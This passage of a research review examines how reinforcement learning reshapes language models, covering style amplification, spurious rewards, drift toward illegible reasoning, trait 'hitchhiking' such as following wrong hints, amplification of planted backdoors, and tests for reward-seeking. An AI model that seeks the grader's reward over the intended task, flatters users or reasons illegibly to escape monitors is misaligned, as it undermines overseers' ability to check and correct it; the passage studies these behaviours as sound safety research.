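With a KL penalty, the best possible policy is a reweighted version of the starting model, so a training run can reach its optimum and still stay near the pretrained prior. Without a penalty, a model could earn the maximum reward whether it reasons in plain English or in a shorthand that nobody else can read. Training can also stop far from any maximum, as in the runs by Yue and colleagues, where single-attempt accuracy stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

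### One pretrained style takes over

The clearest support for the first prediction comes from models whose pretraining text the researchers chose. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with up to three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions written as short programs. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million with solutions also in code but in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million with solutions in ordinary language. Each collection has recognizable features, so the researchers could tell which one a response resembled.

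They then trained the models with RL on GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers. The smaller model, pretrained on all three collections, mixed the styles at first. Within one pass through the training problems, it wrote almost everything in the style of TinyGSM, and its accuracy rose fastest then. By the end of training, pass@64 had dropped slightly. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some solutions in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same single-attempt accuracy.

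RL sometimes made a style dominant even when another was more common at the start. In another run, the smaller model started with 62% of its responses in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, and RL still made TinyGSM dominant. RL also sometimes favored the less accurate style. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began RL with a similar mix of styles, and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but RL favored OpenMathInstruct1. The model ended up less accurate than in the run where TinyGSM became dominant.

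Model size also mattered. The billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections moved toward ordinary language during RL, although this was its rarest style at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. If RL had only reweighted the styles by their initial average reward, it would have favored TinyGSM. One possible explanation is that the larger model improved faster at solving problems in ordinary language, the style with the most room to improve. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models are better able to answer correctly without relying on simple code.

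RL also produced gains that a change of style cannot easily explain. After RL on GSM8K alone, billion-parameter models did better on the harder MATH-500 problems. The three models pretrained on data that included OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points, while the two without it gained 4 to 5. Pretraining therefore affected how much a model improved through RL as well as which style it adopted.

These experiments only partly support the first prediction. RL amplified a style already present in the base model, but the frequency and accuracy of each style would not have been enough to predict which style it would amplify. The researchers also sorted responses by styles from the pretraining text, which is poorly suited to detecting a new way of solving problems.

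### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mostly brings out what pretraining supplied, even a meaningless reward might help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from meaningless rewards.

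Shao and colleagues attribute the result to how Qwen2.5-Math models tend to reason by writing code, which works well for them on these problems. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses containing code from about 65% to more than 90%. Random rewards should not favor any response on average, since they raise and lower the probability of each one equally often. The researchers attribute the shift under random rewards to clipping, which restrains rare tokens more than likely ones. Random rewards could then strengthen a model's existing tendencies, which would raise accuracy only if those tendencies were helpful.

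*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, which is that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often produce the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily and random ones did not. The two explanations are compatible, because strengthening a model's likeliest responses could also help it recall answers it has memorized. Either way, one model family's gain on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence about what the model learned from the reward.

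### Reasoning text that drifts away from human language

The best evidence for the second prediction comes from the text that models write before their answers. A reward for the final answer does not directly score that text, and the reasoning of some RL-trained models has become hard to read. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and evaluators found passages of apparent nonsense in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies when this happens.

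They define the language drift of a policy π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ),

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Drift is large when the model gives very low probability to things people often write.

Their first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They model a training run as any sequence of policies whose average reward never falls. Starting from any policy, one can move almost all the probability of readable reasoning onto strings that nobody would write, while keeping the answers just as accurate. The reward stays the same, so their definition allows this. SFT does not permit it when it trains on reasoning as well as answers, because it penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to the readable solutions in its training data.

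The theorem describes what the reward allows and doesn't predict what training will do. A model that starts out writing English rarely samples anything else, so training has little else to reinforce. Sullivan and Koller state that RLVR does not by itself cause drift, and they cite work suggesting that RL tends to find solutions close to the base model.

Their definition also counts some harmless changes as drift. If a model always wrote the same clear English solution, it would give almost no probability to the other solutions that people write, so its drift would be very large. Ordinary sharpening therefore increases drift by this measure, even when every response stays readable.

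The same problem affects another of their theorems, which holds that any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. Suppose people reach the right answer to a problem 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 10%. A model that reasons just as they do but is right 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14. At 99.999% the drift is 0.83, and it grows without limit as the last errors disappear, even though the model differs from people only in making fewer mistakes.

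Sullivan and Koller accept that the required drift can come from the answers alone, but argue that such drift still matters because, if people usually reason their way to a wrong answer on a hard problem, a model that writes the same reasoning and then gives the right answer must mean something different by it. This is a fair point about problems people usually fail, but it doesn't show that a model must become unreadable to solve them. The model could instead write correct reasoning that people rarely produce but can follow.

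### Drift on tasks the base model cannot already do

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K to see when drift happens in practice. For each model, they did five runs of SFT on worked solutions and five of RLVR. They expected drift only when the base model could not already do the task.

They measured drift indirectly, through legibility. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points and asked three other language models to guess the final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question. The reasoning is easy to follow if these guesses often match the trained model's own answer, right or wrong. In the table, accuracy is in percent, and a negative number in the last column means the RLVR models' reasoning was harder to follow than the SFT models'.

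| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 79 | 63 | 0.02 |

The base models kept inventing further questions after answering, so the first column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. During RL, only the last answer counted. Qwen scored 20% on last answers before training, so about two-thirds of its gain could come from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and only their reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after SFT. It was still harder to follow when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

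Separate RLVR runs also seemed to diverge from one another. For Llama and Gemma, models from different RLVR runs were worse at following one another's reasoning than models from different SFT runs. If this holds for larger models, a developer could not rely on one model to monitor another just because both had the same training.

The results fit the hypothesis, but three models tested on one dataset are little evidence for it. RL is compared with SFT on clear human-written solutions, so some of the difference may reflect what SFT improved. A weak base model's solutions may have been hard to follow before RL. The researchers call Llama's improvement novel behavior because its accuracy nearly tripled, but accuracy on a single attempt can't show that the behavior was absent from the base model.

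Gemma, the weakest model, drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller suggest that when a task is too hard, too few rollouts succeed to move the model far. A model may therefore stay close to its pretraining either because it can already do the task or because it can hardly do it. The largest changes would then come on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model, which is where Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that RL widened coverage in their word-problem models.

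Odd language in a model's reasoning can sometimes help its performance. Sullivan and Koller cite a study by Jose (2025) in which removing the illegible parts of a model's reasoning considerably lowered its performance. DeepSeek's developers likewise found that rewarding consistent language made responses more readable but somewhat lowered performance. In such cases, pressure toward the reward conflicts with pressure toward the pretrained prior.

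### How selection makes a rare trait common

Both predictions describe where training ends. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) instead tracks individual traits to explain why each becomes more or less common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, across several RL pipelines. The framework measures the training pressures that change how often a model shows a trait, to identify which ones make misaligned traits more common so that developers can address the cause.

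Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, developed a separate framework from an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology in 1970. Let s(y) be the amount of some trait in response y, such as 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 if it does not. Let T be the average of s over the model's responses, and let ω(y) be the probability of y after an update divided by its probability before. Then

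change in T = Cov[ ω(y), s(y) ],

where the covariance is over responses drawn before the update. The proof takes one line. The new average of s is the old average of ω·s, and ω itself averages one, so subtracting the old average of s leaves the covariance.

A trait therefore spreads if the responses that show it tend to gain probability, even if the trait did nothing to earn the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to an experiment by the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred foxes only for tameness and, within a few generations, also got floppy ears and curled tails.

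Traits inside the network, such as the strength of an internal feature, require a second term because an update may change the score s of the same response. This term is the average of ω times the change in s. It is zero for traits visible in the text.

Suppose a habit appears in 0.2% of a model's responses to a question, and responses with the habit are correct 90% of the time, while the others are correct 30% of the time. If training only reweighted whole responses to that question, the habit would still be rare even when every response was correct. Its odds would have risen by a factor of 90/30 = 3, giving it a share of about 0.6%.

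The outcome is different if training changes how often the model uses the habit on questions in general. If the habit is a strategy with a fixed success rate, as in Liu's mixture of strategies, and training reweights by average reward with β = 1, each step multiplies the odds of the habit by e^0.6, or about 1.82. The first step raises the habit's frequency by less than 0.2 percentage points. The frequency passes 50% at the eleventh step and reaches 94% at the fifteenth. If the model's other responses improve, the habit loses some of its advantage and its frequency grows more slowly.

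In this example, the model had the habit from the start, and every training step only reweighted it. Yet a safety test of 500 responses before training would have had a 37% chance of missing it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ordinary RL raised the rate of a behavior planted during earlier fine-tuning from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training.

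### Following wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on a similar problem, a model's tendency to go along with a user's suggestion. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four options. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint's accuracy varied across runs from 10% to 90%.

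Each model answered 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint, to test whether its answer changed to match the hint. After 100 updates, models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained on hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time were hardly influenced. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so following it earned no extra reward.

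This trait is not entirely unrewarded, since following a mostly reliable hint does earn reward. If the model trained on hints that were right half the time also followed nearly every hint on the training questions, it would have scored only about 50% on them, while doing the arithmetic would have scored 100%. Training would then have left the model far from the best policy, even though it had moved a long way from its starting behavior. Reliance on hints may have spread because it was easier to learn than arithmetic. Once the model always followed hints, its rollouts would seldom contain a correct answer that contradicted the hint.

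A second experiment tracked internal features in Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. The researchers picked five features that correlated with correct answers before training, five that correlated with wrong answers and five that correlated with neither. To remove the second term of the equation, they trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features. The features correlated with correct answers generally grew stronger and those correlated with wrong answers weaker, mostly within three to five steps, while accuracy kept rising for longer. A trait's initial correlation with reward may therefore indicate the direction of its change, but not the size.

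In both experiments the equation matched the measured changes closely. The equation is true by definition, so the match is more a check on the researchers' sampling than a discovery about RL. As Soubki and colleagues point out, the equation needs the probabilities from after each update, so it can't predict a change, only account for it afterward. If a model gives every response some probability, the equation also holds for any update to it, including an update that teaches a new skill. Describing a change as selection therefore doesn't show that RL, in any useful sense, only reweighted existing behaviors.

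One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows an unwanted trait. In the example of the rare habit, a penalty above 0.6 would outweigh the habit's advantage and make it rarer. This works only for traits that developers have thought of and can detect.

### Exploration and reward-seeking

Starting out rare delays a trait less than one might expect, provided that training samples it. In the example, a habit that began at one in 100,000 responses would pass 50% after 20 ideal steps instead of 11. Real training must sample the habit before it can reinforce it. With 128 rollouts per update, as in the hint experiment, the habit would appear about once in 780 updates, and a single success might not be enough to establish it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about a model's motivations, the internal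 features that shape its behavior across many situations. Training can reinforce only the motivations it samples during exploration, so two runs with the same reward can reinforce different ones.

In this context, safety researchers worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that instead of the intended task. The second prediction suggests that reward-seeking should eventually become common, because it can earn reward on any task, while a habit that suits only geometry problems earns reward only on those.

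*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out less probable and still dominate after training if the RL tasks are varied enough, so a low prior delays it but doesn't rule it out. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability requires multiplying the variety of tasks by roughly the same factor for reward-seeking to dominate. The model doesn't estimate where real training lies relative to this threshold.

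Direct evidence is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking that starts from several checkpoints of an RLVR run. They fine-tune each checkpoint on invented documents describing what its grader rewards and another standard, such as users' preferences or the law, then check whether checkpoints with more RL are more inclined to follow the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find this pattern. The negative result covers only one model, whose RLVR may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking.

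So far, neither prediction holds in general. Small models trained on familiar mathematics stayed close to styles they had learned in pretraining. Models that had to learn more drifted further, at least in writing style. The model that learned to follow hints moved far from its starting point without coming near the optimum, because a shortcut that worked some of the time displaced the behavior that would have earned more reward. How close a model comes to the optimum depends on what the task requires, which behaviors the model samples and how long training lasts.

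Whether RL only reweights existing behaviors matters less for safety than it first appears. A base model trained on a large part of the internet can produce deception, flattery and code that cheats on tests, and reweighting can make any of these common if it correlates with reward. Finding a behavior in the base model shows where it came from, but is little help in predicting how often the trained model will do it. Developers can learn that only by measuring the behavior during and after RL, and a behavior that looks negligible at one checkpoint may be common a few dozen updates later.
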